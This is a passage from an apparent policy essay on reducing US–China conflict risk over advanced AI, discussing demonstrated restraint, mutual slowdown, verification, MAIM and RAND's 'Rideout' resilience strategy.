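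Another way to reduce the danger is to make rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not "trample" them if AI gave it the power to do so. The United States would not need to convince them completely, because a rival that was still worried but thought it would probably survive might decide against a war. The paper presents restraint as one option to weigh against others, such as keeping AI abilities balanced between countries or not building superintelligence.

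The promise is hard to trust because it has to hold after the country making it has become too powerful to punish. Delaney mentions one possible safeguard, which is to train American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to prevent anyone from building a system without this rule. China would have to trust that the rule was real and that nobody could remove it. Israel faced a simpler version of this problem with Iraq, which could end its promise under the NPT by leaving the treaty.

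Mutual restraint requires less trust, because each side gives something up and can watch the other. Delaney thinks a China frightened enough to sabotage American AI might also agree to slow its own work if the United States slowed down too. But without good verification, each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would be tempted to do the same.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) set out RAND's "Rideout" strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI by making its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and developing ways to counter new weapons that AI might give its rivals. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It does not depend on an agreement, and it is not meant to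 win the race or slow it down.

In the inequality above, resilience lowers *r*, the share of the danger that an attack would remove. Countermeasures lower *L*, because a rival's AGI would do less harm. Both give leaders on either side less reason to strike first, and neither requires them to know exactly how far the other side has got. This is an advantage over MAIM, which works only if governments can recognise the right moment to attack.

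Rideout also conflicts with MAIM, because it protects data centres that MAIM would keep exposed. Mueller acknowledges in his earlier chapter that a state cannot maximise both protection and reassurance. Protection costs money, and companies may resist it if it slows their work. A rival that expected American data centres to become much harder to attack within a few years could also conclude that it had to attack before then. Israel reasoned this way about reactors that were about to start, so the most dangerous period for Rideout could be the years before it is complete.
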